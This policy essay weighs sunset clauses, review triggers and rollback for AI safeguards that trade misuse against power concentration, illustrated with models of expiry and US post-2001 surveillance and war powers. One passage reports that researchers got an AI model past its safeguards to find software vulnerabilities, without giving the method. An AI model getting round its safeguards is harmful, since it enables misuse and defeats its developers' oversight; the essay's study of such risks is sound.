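# Sunset clauses and reversible safeguards when AI risk mitigations conflict

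## How temporary measures can hedge between conflicting AI risks

Governments and AI companies try to limit the dangers of AI by monitoring how people use it, restricting who may use the strongest systems, and, in some proposals, bringing the development of advanced AI under a single project. Some of these measures lower one danger but raise another. When nobody can tell which danger is larger, a possible compromise is to adopt the measure with an end date, a list of findings that would end it sooner, and a plan for undoing it. This approach draws on the economics of irreversible decisions and the legal study of laws that expire.

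### Three risks, and measures that trade one for another

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting control over others, through AI itself or through the measures meant to control AI. Reducing one of these risks can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. An AI system that reliably does what its operator wants is also more useful to an operator who wants to do harm. The essay *Extreme power concentration* starts from the case where alignment is solved and AI still gives immense power to whoever controls it.

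Monitoring is the mildest example of the conflict. When the American company Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customer data to be kept for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the records help its staff study and block "jailbreaks", techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. This reduces misuse, but the records also let one company, and any government able to demand them, see what its customers have asked over the past month.

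On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of cyber-defenders could use. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was worried about misuse because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. But the order also showed that one department could decide by letter who in the world may use a leading AI model. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. Anthropic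 doubted that the order prevented much misuse, because weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities.

Centralizing AI development could reduce some risks and increase others. Davidson and Hadshar examined what would change if all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) moved into one project. Western developers would no longer race each other, which would leave more time for safety work and lower the risk of misalignment. A single project might also protect its models better from thieves who would misuse them. But it could also concentrate power, because it would have no Western competitor to expose its malpractice, less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, and closer ties to the US government. Even the gains are doubtful, since China might speed up in response and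 try harder to steal the models. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively guess that centralizing would do net harm because of power concentration, but their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident in centralizing.

Temporary measures are meant for cases where it is unknown whether a mitigation would help or harm overall, and where some of what people need to know will only emerge later. Both features distinguish this uncertainty from ordinary disagreement about costs.

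### Ending a measure and undoing it

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. American states have long used such clauses for regulatory boards, with four to twelve years between sunset dates. Legislative staff or state auditors usually review a board before its sunset date and recommend that it lapse, change or continue (Mercatus Center, 2015).

A review clause requires someone to reassess a measure by a set date but, unlike a sunset clause, leaves the measure in place if nothing comes of the reassessment. Since 1998, the US Communications Act has required the Federal Communications Commission to review in every even-numbered year whether competition has made its telecommunications rules unnecessary. The rules stay in force even if the review is late.

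A trigger is a defined event or finding that starts a review, relaxes a measure or ends it. In AI policy, triggers have mostly been used to tighten measures. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged companies to make "if-then" commitments, which name in advance the safety measures they will take if their systems prove to have specified dangerous capabilities. A loosening trigger has the same structure but lifts a restriction if tests show that a danger is absent or that a new safeguard contains it. The June 2026 order seems to have lacked a loosening trigger. Anthropic reported that the letter gave no details of the national-security concern, and an order that does not specify the problem can hardly specify the finding that would settle it. Perez found a similar gap in a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam,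 none of which gives a complete account of when a halted system may resume.

Rollback means undoing a measure in practice, including the data, equipment, staff and powers that have built up under it. A measure can end legally long before it is rolled back, and the June order is a small, well-documented case. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several things that outlasted the restriction. A new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised designated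 government partners expanded early access to future models, early sight of its threat reports, and a significant allocation of computing power for government research. Some of this built on earlier cooperation, and much of it may be worth having. Still, an 18-day restriction left a government and a leading AI developer with closer ties that have no set end date.

Drafters sometimes include a continuation clause, which lets activity already authorized go on after the authority for it has expired. The first federal bankruptcy statute in the United States, passed in 1800 for five years, provided that its expiry would not stop proceedings already under way. This makes sense for bankruptcy cases, but in a surveillance law the same wording can keep a power in use well beyond its official end.

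The opposite failure is premature lapse, when a measure ends while people still need it. A sunset clause creates this risk because the measure ends unless someone renews it. A review clause avoids this risk, but a harmful measure may then stay in force because nobody gets round to removing it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The economic argument for caution under uncertainty comes from environmental policy. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, considered a natural area that a planner could preserve or develop. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can still build next year. Nobody yet knows how much future generations will value the wild land, but the planner will learn more over time.

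Suppose the land is worth 12 if built on and will turn out to be worth either 20 or 0 if left wild, with equal chances. A planner who must decide today compares 12 for building with an average of 10 for preservation, and builds. A planner who preserves the land today and decides after learning its wild value will keep it wild if that value is 20 and build if it is 0, for an average of 16. If W is the value wild and B the value built, the first planner gets max(E[W], E[B]) and the second gets E[max(W, B)], which is never smaller. Economists call the difference, here 4, quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It has to be weighed against what is lost by waiting, so the planner should wait only if building a year earlier would bring in less than 4.

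The extra value exists only when there is uncertainty, a step that cannot be reversed, and the prospect of learning more. It does not depend on any special fear of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, related the idea to later work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on how companies decide when to invest money they cannot get back.

The argument supports holding back only when the irreversibility lies on one side. The OECD points out that a policy's costs and benefits can both be irreversible, and AI presents the problem on both sides. A monitoring system comes with databases and agencies that may be hard to dismantle, while a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, cannot be recalled after someone has stolen and copied them. Waiting can also make regulation harder. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality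 as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, applies the "Collingridge dilemma" to AI: lawmakers cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it has spread, and by then it is difficult to regulate.

Option value is a reason for a government to choose the course that keeps the most options open, whether that means acting first or waiting. Supporters of temporary measures say these measures do that, because they reduce the danger now and allow a change of mind later. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that a change of mind will take effect.

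### What changes when a law expires by default

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) gives the fullest theory of why an expiry date matters. A legislature can repeal a permanent law or renew a temporary one, so the two formally differ only in what happens when nobody acts. But passing any law takes time, bargaining and votes, while blocking one is easy. In the year a temporary law expires, that work falls on supporters who want renewal rather than on critics who want repeal. Gersen writes of transaction costs, but the practical effect is close to shifting the burden of proof.

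This reasoning dates back to the first US Congress. When it debated whether a tariff law should expire, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. With an end date, either could block its renewal instead. The Constitution's two-year limit on army funding was an early use of an expiry date against concentrated power. Alexander Hamilton defended it in a similar spirit, arguing that legislators would have to vote again on keeping an army, in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would have a regular occasion to raise the alarm.

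Gersen adds three ways that deciding in stages improves the information behind a law. Lawmakers know more at the second decision than at the first, so they can correct mistakes, which matters most when the first decision was likely to be wrong. Public alarm after a shocking event often overstates the danger, and an expiry date lets the alarm fade before the policy becomes permanent. Lobbyists who must return for a renewal have a reason to be honest the first time, because legislators can punish them later. Gersen therefore favors a presumption for temporary laws in response to newly recognized risks.

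Gersen's own evidence is mixed. Congress made a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, yet it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, a three-year federal backstop for insurers, came closest to the situation his theory describes, in which a risk is new and estimates of its size are very poor. Insurers told Congress that terrorism, unlike natural disasters, was uninsurable without federal help. They said little about the fact that private markets had not consistently insured natural disasters without government help either, or that parts of the industry had spent years asking for a federal backstop there too. The prospect of having to seek renewal should have discouraged this sort of testimony, but Gersen concedes that it apparently did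 not. Congress then renewed the program with somewhat higher thresholds for federal payment and another expiry date, which is a modest sign of learning.

Treating a temporary law as an experiment is difficult because people behave differently when they know a rule will expire. They may rush to collect a benefit before it ends, which makes the law look more effective than it is, or avoid an expensive adjustment by waiting for the law to expire, which makes it look useless. Congress would then make the wrong decisions about which laws to extend. An AI developer facing a one-year security rule might well wait for it to expire. Gersen advises relying on expiry dates mainly where the useful information will come from outside sources, such as scientific research, rather than from how people respond to the law.

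Kysar (2011) doubts the benefits more broadly, arguing that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her argument is compelling for tax law but that she extends it too far beyond that field. Their reply seems right, though it leaves AI measures to be judged on their own features. AI proposals already vary in what they would make temporary. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests sunset clauses on the decision-making authority of AI systems themselves, together with central oversight bodies that have subpoena power. Those clauses would limit what people delegate to machines, and whether the overseers' own powers should expire is a separate question.

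### A two-period example

A small calculation shows how much the value of a temporary measure depends on whether it ends when it should. Suppose a government can adopt a measure for two periods. With probability p the measure helps and is worth g in each period. Otherwise it does harm, with a loss of L in each period. Everyone learns which is true at the end of the first period. A harmful measure is then rolled back with probability r, while a useful one lapses anyway with probability q. Doing nothing is worth 0.

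A useful measure yields g in the first period and g again in the second unless it lapses, so g·(2−q) on average. A harmful one costs L in the first period and L again unless it ends, so L·(2−r). The value of the temporary measure is therefore

p·g·(2−q) − (1−p)·L·(2−r).

With even odds and equal stakes (p = 1/2 and g = L = 10), the measure's value reduces to 5(r−q). It is worth adopting only if r > q, meaning the government is more likely to end a bad measure than to lose a good one. The value is zero if the clause ends every measure on schedule, useful or not (r = q = 1), or if lawmakers always renew it (r = q = 0).

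If the possible harm is larger, at L = 15, and a useful measure never lapses, the value is 7.5r − 5, which is positive only if r exceeds 2/3. With a risk of premature lapse, r must be higher. At q = 0.2 the measure needs r above 0.8, and at q = 0.5 it only breaks even if rollback is certain. With L = 30 the measure loses 5 on average even if rollback is certain and no useful measure lapses, because rollback prevents harm only in the second period.

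The formula also shows the effect of the expiry date alone. A permanent measure is the case r = q = 0. Compared with a permanent measure, the expiry date adds (1−p)·L·r, the harm it prevents, and subtracts p·g·q, the benefit it loses. A temporary measure can therefore be better than a permanent one and still be worse than no measure.

A stronger alternative than never acting is to wait one period, learn the truth, and adopt the measure only if it is needed. Late adoption may fail because the technology has spread or opponents have organized. If it succeeds with probability a, waiting is worth p·a·g, or 5a with the numbers above. At L = 10, the temporary measure beats waiting only when r − q is greater than a. At L = 15, once late adoption has an even chance of working, the temporary measure can at best tie with waiting, and only if rollback is certain.

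| Harm per period (L) | Rollback (r) | Lapse (q) | Temporary measure | Permanent measure | Waiting (a = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +4 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 0 | +1.75 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.25 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | −5 | −20 | +2.5 |

The temporary measure is the best choice only in the first row, partly because of the value chosen for a. If late adoption has only a one-in-five chance of working, waiting is worth 1, and the temporary measure is also best in the third row. People who disagree about a temporary AI restriction may therefore agree completely about its expiry clause and differ only on whether next year would be too late to act.

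### What the example leaves out

The calculation measures g and L on the same scale. In practice, g might be a lower chance of a cyberattack and L a higher chance of an unaccountable government, and people who agree on all the facts can still weigh those differently. The calculation also leaves out three other things that could change the answer.

The table assumes that no catastrophe happens in the first period. Suppose instead that going without a needed measure for that period carries a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000. If there is a 50% chance that the measure is needed, this lowers the value of waiting by about 5, enough to turn every entry in the table's last column negative. If a harmful measure carries a 1% chance that its holders seize power for good in the first period, with a loss of the same size, the value of the temporary measure also falls by 5. The decision then depends far more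 on two small probabilities that nobody can estimate well than on everyday gains and losses. An expiry date doesn't protect against either event, because both happen before it arrives.

The example also assumes that the truth about the measure will emerge whether or not anyone tries it. Sometimes only a trial can reveal it. In that case, a government facing L = 15 would learn nothing by waiting and would still not adopt the measure in period two, for a value of 0. A trial is worth more than that if r is above 2/3. This is the best argument for acting first, but some measures cut off the evidence needed to judge them. For instance, restricting a model to a few approved users also reduces the number of outsiders who can test how dangerous it is.

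Lastly, the example fixes r, as if a neutral party ended harmful measures at a known rate. Real reviewers can have a stake in renewal. An agency may depend on the power under review for its budget and staff, and it often holds most of the evidence on whether the power works. Gersen observes that legislators may also gain more from interest groups through a series of short-term deals than through one lasting deal. These incentives are one source of the ratchet effect, in which powers taken in a crisis tend not to shrink back fully afterwards. The problem is worst for measures that concentrate power, because the harm itself makes the reviewer more able to refuse to reverse it. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a centralized AI project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become very powerful. In the table, a fall in r from 0.9 to 0.5 turns the measure with L = 15 from a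 gain of 1.75 into a loss of 1.25, even if the wording of the sunset clause stays the same.

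## American powers granted after September 2001, with and without expiry dates

In the seven weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government gained new powers with three different rules for when they would end. On September 14, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency, which lapses each year unless the president renews it. On September 18, he signed an authorization to use military force that has no end date. The USA PATRIOT Act, which he signed on October 26, widened the surveillance powers of police and intelligence agencies, and Congress set part of it to expire at the end of 2005. Because all three responded to the same attacks, comparing them gives a rough idea of what an expiry date changes.

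### The sixteen temporary provisions

Most of the PATRIOT Act was permanent from the start. Only 16 of its more than 150 provisions had an expiry date, and some of the most controversial had none, according to *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004), a briefing by the civil-liberties group CDT. Section 213, for instance, permanently allowed "sneak and peek" searches, in which police enter a building and tell the owner only afterwards.

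Section 224 set the date for the 16, and Doyle (2005), in *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, went through them for Congress six months before they were due to end. Sections 206 and 215 later caused most of the dispute. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to the next, and Section 215 let the FBI demand almost any kind of record in an intelligence investigation. The other 14 were a mixed group:

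- Sections 201 and 202 added terrorism and computer crimes to the offenses for which police may seek a wiretap.
- Sections 203(b), 203(d) and 218 made it easier for criminal investigators and intelligence agencies to work together.
- Sections 204, 207 and 214 loosened or clarified the rules for intelligence surveillance.
- Sections 209, 212, 217 and 220 dealt with voicemail, emergency disclosures, computer intruders and nationwide search warrants.
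- Section 225 shielded companies that helped with wiretaps from lawsuits.
- Section 223 provided for damages and discipline when officials violated people's privacy.

Section 223 was a safeguard, and it had the same expiry date as the powers it was meant to limit. In 2004 Congress added a seventeenth temporary power, the "lone wolf" provision. It allows surveillance of a foreigner engaged in international terrorism even if no evidence links that person to a foreign government or group.

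Even before the first deadline, it was clear that expiry would change less than the wording suggested. Section 212 let internet and phone companies hand over customers' messages in an emergency. In 2002 Congress passed a broader, permanent version in another law, which made Section 212's expiry irrelevant, as the digital-rights group EFF pointed out. Section 224 also kept the temporary powers available for any foreign-intelligence investigation that had begun before the expiry date, and for any offense or "potential offense" that had begun or occurred by then. Doyle read the first part as allowing agents to continue or start using an expired power in any investigation already open. The meaning of "potential offense" was less clear, but the term probably covered conduct from before the deadline that investigators recognized as criminal only later.

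### The first deadline

By 2005 Congress had some evidence of how the government had used its new powers. An official testified that investigators had used terrorism wiretaps under Section 201 four times, in two cases, and computer-crime wiretaps under Section 202 twice. One of the terrorism cases concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who wanted hand grenades to bomb abortion clinics. The computer-crime case had grown into a drug investigation. Doyle noted that critics might call both sections unnecessary, because older laws already allowed wiretaps for drug and explosives offenses.

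This evidence made little difference to what Congress kept. In July 2005 the House passed a bill that, according to JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006), removed the expiry dates from almost all the controversial provisions and made only small changes to a few. A group of senators blocked the final version in December, on the day *The New York Times* revealed that Bush had secretly let the National Security Agency (NSA) spy on people inside the country without warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 (H.R. 3199)* describes two stopgap laws that moved the deadline first to February 3 and then to March 10, 2006.

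On March 9, 2006, Bush signed a law that made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and gave Sections 206 and 215, together with the lone-wolf power, a new expiry date of December 31, 2009. The first deadline therefore ended none of the original provisions, but it did produce some new limits. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists the main ones. Agents using a roving wiretap had to tell the court within ten days of starting to monitor a new phone or place. Companies could challenge a Section 215 order before a judge, and only three senior FBI officials could approve requests for library, medical or tax records.

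Congress also used the deadline to revise a power that had no expiry date: national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain records without a court's approval. The 2006 law changed the rules for issuing and reviewing the letters, but they remained a problem. The Cato Institute's *Leashing the Surveillance State* (2011) cited internal government audits that had found widespread misuse, and called for an expiry date on the letters too.

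The main votes on the temporary provisions were as follows.

| Law signed | New expiry date | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | December 31, 2005 | 357–66 | 98–1 |
| March 2006 | December 31, 2009 | 251–174 | 89–10 |
| February 2010 | February 28, 2011 | 315–97 | voice vote |
| February 2011 | May 27, 2011 | 279–143 | 86–12 |
| May 2011 | June 1, 2015 | 250–153 | 72–23 |
| June 2015 | December 15, 2019 | 338–88 | 67–32 |

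Congress set nine new expiry dates between 2005 and 2019, counting stopgap extensions. Five of the nine extensions lasted about three months or less, which left little time to study the powers. Only the laws of 2006 and 2015 made substantive changes to them.

### How Section 215 came to cover the country's phone calls

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a secret court to approve intelligence surveillance. Before 2001 the FBI could use the act to obtain records from only four kinds of business: transport and other common carriers, hotels and similar places, storage facilities, and vehicle rental companies. Agents also had to give specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible things" and dropped that requirement. The 2006 renewal required agents to show reasonable grounds to believe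 the records were relevant to an investigation.

The NSA's bulk collection of phone records made Section 215 famous, but it began in late 2001 on the president's authority alone, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. The president renewed that authority every 30 to 45 days until early 2006. This was the shortest formal time limit of any power in this history, but it never ended the program, because the executive branch both ran the program and decided whether to continue it.

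In May 2006, the FISA court accepted Section 215 as the program's new legal basis. Congress had tightened the section some ten weeks earlier, adding a requirement that the records sought be relevant. The government justified collecting nearly all phone records by arguing in effect that everyone's were relevant to finding terrorists, since agents could not know in advance which records they would need.

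Certain phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their calling records every day. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. The NSA kept them for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The search returned the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million numbers.

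The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the program had no adequate basis in Section 215. For example, the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and the law gave the FBI, not the NSA, the right to receive them. The Board also could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might well have found anyway. The Board saw no evidence of deliberate abuse, but it considered a government database of nearly every citizen's calls a serious shift of power from citizens to the state.

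The bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 was intrusive, legally doubtful and hardly useful, so it is the sort of measure an expiry date should end. But Congress renewed Section 215 four times while the program ran in secret.

### What members could know when they voted

How much information a member of Congress could see depended on their committee seats and, in 2011, on their chamber. Before the 2010 and 2011 renewals, the intelligence and judiciary committees received the FISA court's original order and the government's application for it. Other members could not read either document and had access at most to a five-page briefing paper and meetings with officials. They had to read the paper in a secure room, within a limited time, and could not copy it or take their notes away. Their personal staff could not help because they are not eligible for the necessary clearance.

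In 2010 the intelligence committees offered the paper to every member of both chambers. In 2011 the Senate committee did so again, but the House committee did not. Representatives who took office that January were therefore asked to extend Section 215 for four years without having had access to even this summary.

The paper disclosed the central fact, that the court's orders covered "substantially all" of the calls handled by certain companies, including calls within the United States. But it did not make clear that the aim was to collect essentially all phone records, or mention that one search could open the records of thousands of people. It referred to compliance problems without revealing their extent, although the FISA court had found in 2009 that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow the court's rules. The paper also contained no legal analysis, and the court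 did not write an opinion explaining its reading of Section 215 until August 2013.

The Senate Intelligence Committee (2013) gave a more favorable account, stressing that every senator had access to information on the program before voting. That is correct, and a diligent senator could have learned the essentials, but senators couldn't take the legal theory to an outside lawyer or ask constituents what they thought of it. Gersen's argument that lawmakers know more at the second decision than at the first depends on evidence reaching the people who vote, and here the agencies that wanted renewal controlled most of that evidence.

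Renewal strengthened the government's legal position. Courts sometimes presume that when Congress reenacts a law unchanged, it accepts how officials and judges have interpreted it. After the bulk collection program became public, the government used this doctrine to argue that Congress had approved it by extending Section 215, and a FISA court judge agreed. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected the argument because Congress had only extended the expiry date and most legislators had no fair way to judge a secret interpretation. If courts accept such arguments, however, renewing a power can widen it even when legislators don't know how it has been interpreted.

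### The lapse of 2015

In June 2013 newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. Section 215 was next due to expire on June 1, 2015. Three weeks earlier, a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorized bulk collection. The Senate could not agree on a bill in time, and the three remaining temporary powers expired. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived them until December 2019 and banned bulk collection under Section 215.

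The one-day lapse had almost no practical effect, because the continuation clause kept the powers in force for existing investigations. The new law's ban on bulk collection took effect only after 180 days, and the FISA court let the NSA resume collection in the meantime. The program stopped on November 29, 2015, almost six months after its legal basis had first expired.

A narrower system replaced it, in which agents had to start from a "specific selection term", such as a particular person or phone number. In terrorism cases they could also obtain one further set of records. In an example from Liu, if Alice called Bob and Bob called Charles, an order naming Alice's number could produce records of both calls. In 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive, and it had to delete three years' worth of data. The NSA later suspended the program, but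 in 2019 the administration still asked Congress to make the program's legal authority permanent.

The expiry date contributed to the reform of 2015 but was not its only cause. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends expiry dates but accepts that leaks, internal investigations and revelations of abuse started the best-known surveillance debates of this century. The deadline meant that supporters of bulk collection could no longer keep it by blocking every bill, because they would lose Section 215 altogether if none passed.

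### The lapse of 2020

Congress extended the three powers once more, in a spending bill, to March 15, 2020. Four days before that deadline, the House voted 278–136 for a longer renewal that would have ended the phone-records program for good and barred agents from using Section 215 to collect people's location data. The Senate instead passed a 77-day extension on March 16, according to FPRI's *The FBI’s FISA Process Is Broken, But It Won’t Be Fixed* (2020). The New York Times reported that the House did not take up the extension when members briefly returned to vote on a pandemic stimulus package.

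In May the Senate passed its own version of the House bill by 80 votes to 16. President Donald Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, then threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped their planned vote. On June 1 the House asked for a conference with the Senate to reconcile the two versions, but Congress took no further action. The powers ended even though majorities in both chambers had voted to keep them in some form, and the new limits on them never became law.

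The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the three powers as expired in April 2024. The law on business records has gone back to its wording of October 25, 2001, which covers four kinds of business and requires specific facts. The court can no longer order unnamed companies to assist with a new roving wiretap. But the 14 provisions made permanent in 2006 were unaffected, and the continuation clause still applies. According to Liu, a foreigner who was engaged in international terrorism before March 15, 2020, still counts as a lone wolf in an application made today. Investigations of organizations such as al-Qaeda can stay open for decades, so part of the expired law may remain usable for as long.

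Whether the lapse was premature depends on the power. In 2009 the Justice Department acknowledged that it had never used the lone-wolf provision in an investigation, but Congress still renewed it several times. Jamil Jaffer, a national-security lawyer, told senators considering another renewal that Congress had consistently reauthorized the lone-wolf and roving powers with little debate. The NSA had already stopped using the phone-records authority. The case that investigators lost something useful is stronger for the broader access to business records. The continuation clause kept the powers available in old cases. This probably made the lapse easier to tolerate, but it also weakened the pressure on Congress to decide what the law should be.

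### Military force without an end date

The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force passed the Senate 98–0 and the House 420–1. It allows the president to use force against those who planned, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or who harbored the attackers. Congress had rejected a broader White House draft that would have covered any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. According to Lauenroth, members relied on the law's limits on target and purpose, and on their ability to change it later. Barbara Lee, the only representative to vote against it, warned of an open-ended war.

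Congress could have added an expiry date. According to Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact*, ten earlier authorizations of force had one, almost a third of the total. The 1983 authorization for Lebanon was limited to 18 months, and the 1993 authorization for Somalia to about five. American troops left Somalia on time, although President Bill Clinton had already announced the same deadline.

Presidents expanded their use of the 2001 authorization despite the limits written into it. By 2018 they had cited it nearly forty times, for actions in countries including Somalia, Yemen, Libya and Niger. They extended it to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda and, from 2014, to the Islamic State (ISIS), which had broken with al-Qaeda. Many legal scholars thought this went beyond the text, but congressional leaders of both parties chose in 2014 not to hold a vote on a new authorization. Lauenroth attributes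 this choice to political risk, because the air campaign against ISIS was popular and members could support it without being responsible if it went wrong.

A second authorization, passed in October 2002 for the war in Iraq, also lacked an end date. It authorized force to defend the country against the threat from Iraq and to enforce United Nations resolutions on Iraq. In January 2020 the Trump administration cited it as a legal basis for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Congress responded by passing a resolution against unauthorized hostilities with Iran, 55–45 in the Senate and 227–186 in the House. Trump vetoed it, and Congress failed to override the veto.

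Ending the authorization was difficult even with President Joe Biden's support. The House voted 268–161 to repeal it in 2021, but the Senate never voted on the bill. In 2023 the Senate voted 66–30 for repeal, but the House did not act. Congress repealed the authorization in the annual defense bill that Trump signed in December 2025, 14 years after the last American combat troops of the original war had left Iraq. Permanent powers can therefore end if the president doesn't object and the repeal is part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. The 2025 law left the 2001 authorization in force.

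### The emergency that the president renews

The emergency declared on September 14, 2001 gave the president extra authority over military personnel, such as calling reservists to active duty and exceeding the usual limits on the number of officers. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, such an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it during the 90 days before. This is formally a one-year sunset clause, but the president who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them, and Bush, Barack Obama, Trump and Biden all renewed this emergency every year they could.

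The 1976 act also contained a review clause, which requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. Neither chamber passed a resolution to end one until 2019. This inaction mattered more because ending an emergency had become harder than Congress intended. Originally, the two chambers could end one by simple majority, without the president's approval.

The Supreme Court ruled out that method in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, stay in the United States. The law allowed either chamber of Congress alone to overrule such decisions, and the House did so. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. The ruling invalidated the "legislative vetoes" Congress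 had attached to many grants of power. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone votes, a president can keep a power with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives. Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress voted to end it, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but Biden signed that resolution. He had planned to end the emergency himself a month later.

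### Do expiry dates restrain governments or help them?

The legal scholar Emily Berman argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that expiry dates make matters worse. Supporters expect Congress to revisit a crisis law in a calmer atmosphere and correct its excesses. Berman finds that this has not happened. In her view, supporters misjudge how the world will have changed by the expiry date and overlook how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. She adds that when worried legislators insist on an expiry date, they make an overbroad law easier to pass, and the mistake becomes entrenched because the date does not lead Congress to correct it later. Berman concludes that people who care about civil liberties should stop treating expiry dates as an effective protection.

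The PATRIOT Act's record supports much of this. Congress never quite had a calm period in which to consider renewal. The House passed its renewal bill in July 2005, two weeks after bombers killed 52 people in London, and the renewal of February 2010 came two months after a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. The secrecy around Section 215 is a clear case of the executive dominating the decision.

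Lauenroth replies that Berman mistakes correlation for cause. Disasters lead Congress to overreact, and an expiry date is sometimes a sign that members suspect they are overreacting. The two authorizations of force had no expiry dates and still went too far. They show that Congress can overreach without an expiry date, but not that an expiry date never makes overreach more likely. The 2001 authorization is weak evidence on that point, because it passed 420–1 and didn't need an expiry date to win votes.

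The two-period example can show how Berman's claims depend on each other. Suppose a harmful law would pass with probability s if it were permanent, and with probability s + d if it had an expiry date. As before, it does harm L in each period, and r is the chance that it ends after the first. The expected harm is 2Ls without the date and (2−r)L(s+d) with it. The date therefore reduces harm only if

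d/s < r/(2−r).

If r is 0.9, an expiry date could make the law up to 82% more likely to pass and still reduce the harm. If r is 0.1, making the law just over 5% more likely to pass is enough to increase the harm. If the law was certain to pass anyway, d is zero and the date reduces the harm whenever r is above zero.

Two votes on the PATRIOT Act give some evidence of how much support an expiry date adds. The Senate first passed its version on October 11, 2001, without an expiry date, by 96 votes to 1. Two weeks later it passed the final version, which had one, by 98 to 1. The date evidently won over almost no senators. It may have mattered more in the House, where it originated. Members there may have accepted broader powers in exchange for it, but vote counts cannot show whether they did.

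Bulk collection of phone records survived four renewals while it was secret and ended at the first deadline after it became public, which suggests that r depended mostly on disclosure. The history of a related program also supports this. The NSA collected internet records in bulk under FISA's provisions on devices that log the source and destination of communications. Congress had made those provisions permanent in 2006, but the NSA shut the program down in 2011 for operational and resource reasons, four years before the phone program, whose legal basis had an expiry date.

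Lauenroth favors expiry dates because they make it easier for Congress to end a power. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to end a permanent power over a veto, while a temporary one ends if a simple majority in either chamber declines to renew it. Congress can also attach limits to the renewal, and a president who vetoes the renewal loses the whole power. If the 2002 authorization had been about to expire in 2021, he argues, the 268 representatives who voted for repeal could have ended it without the Senate or the president.

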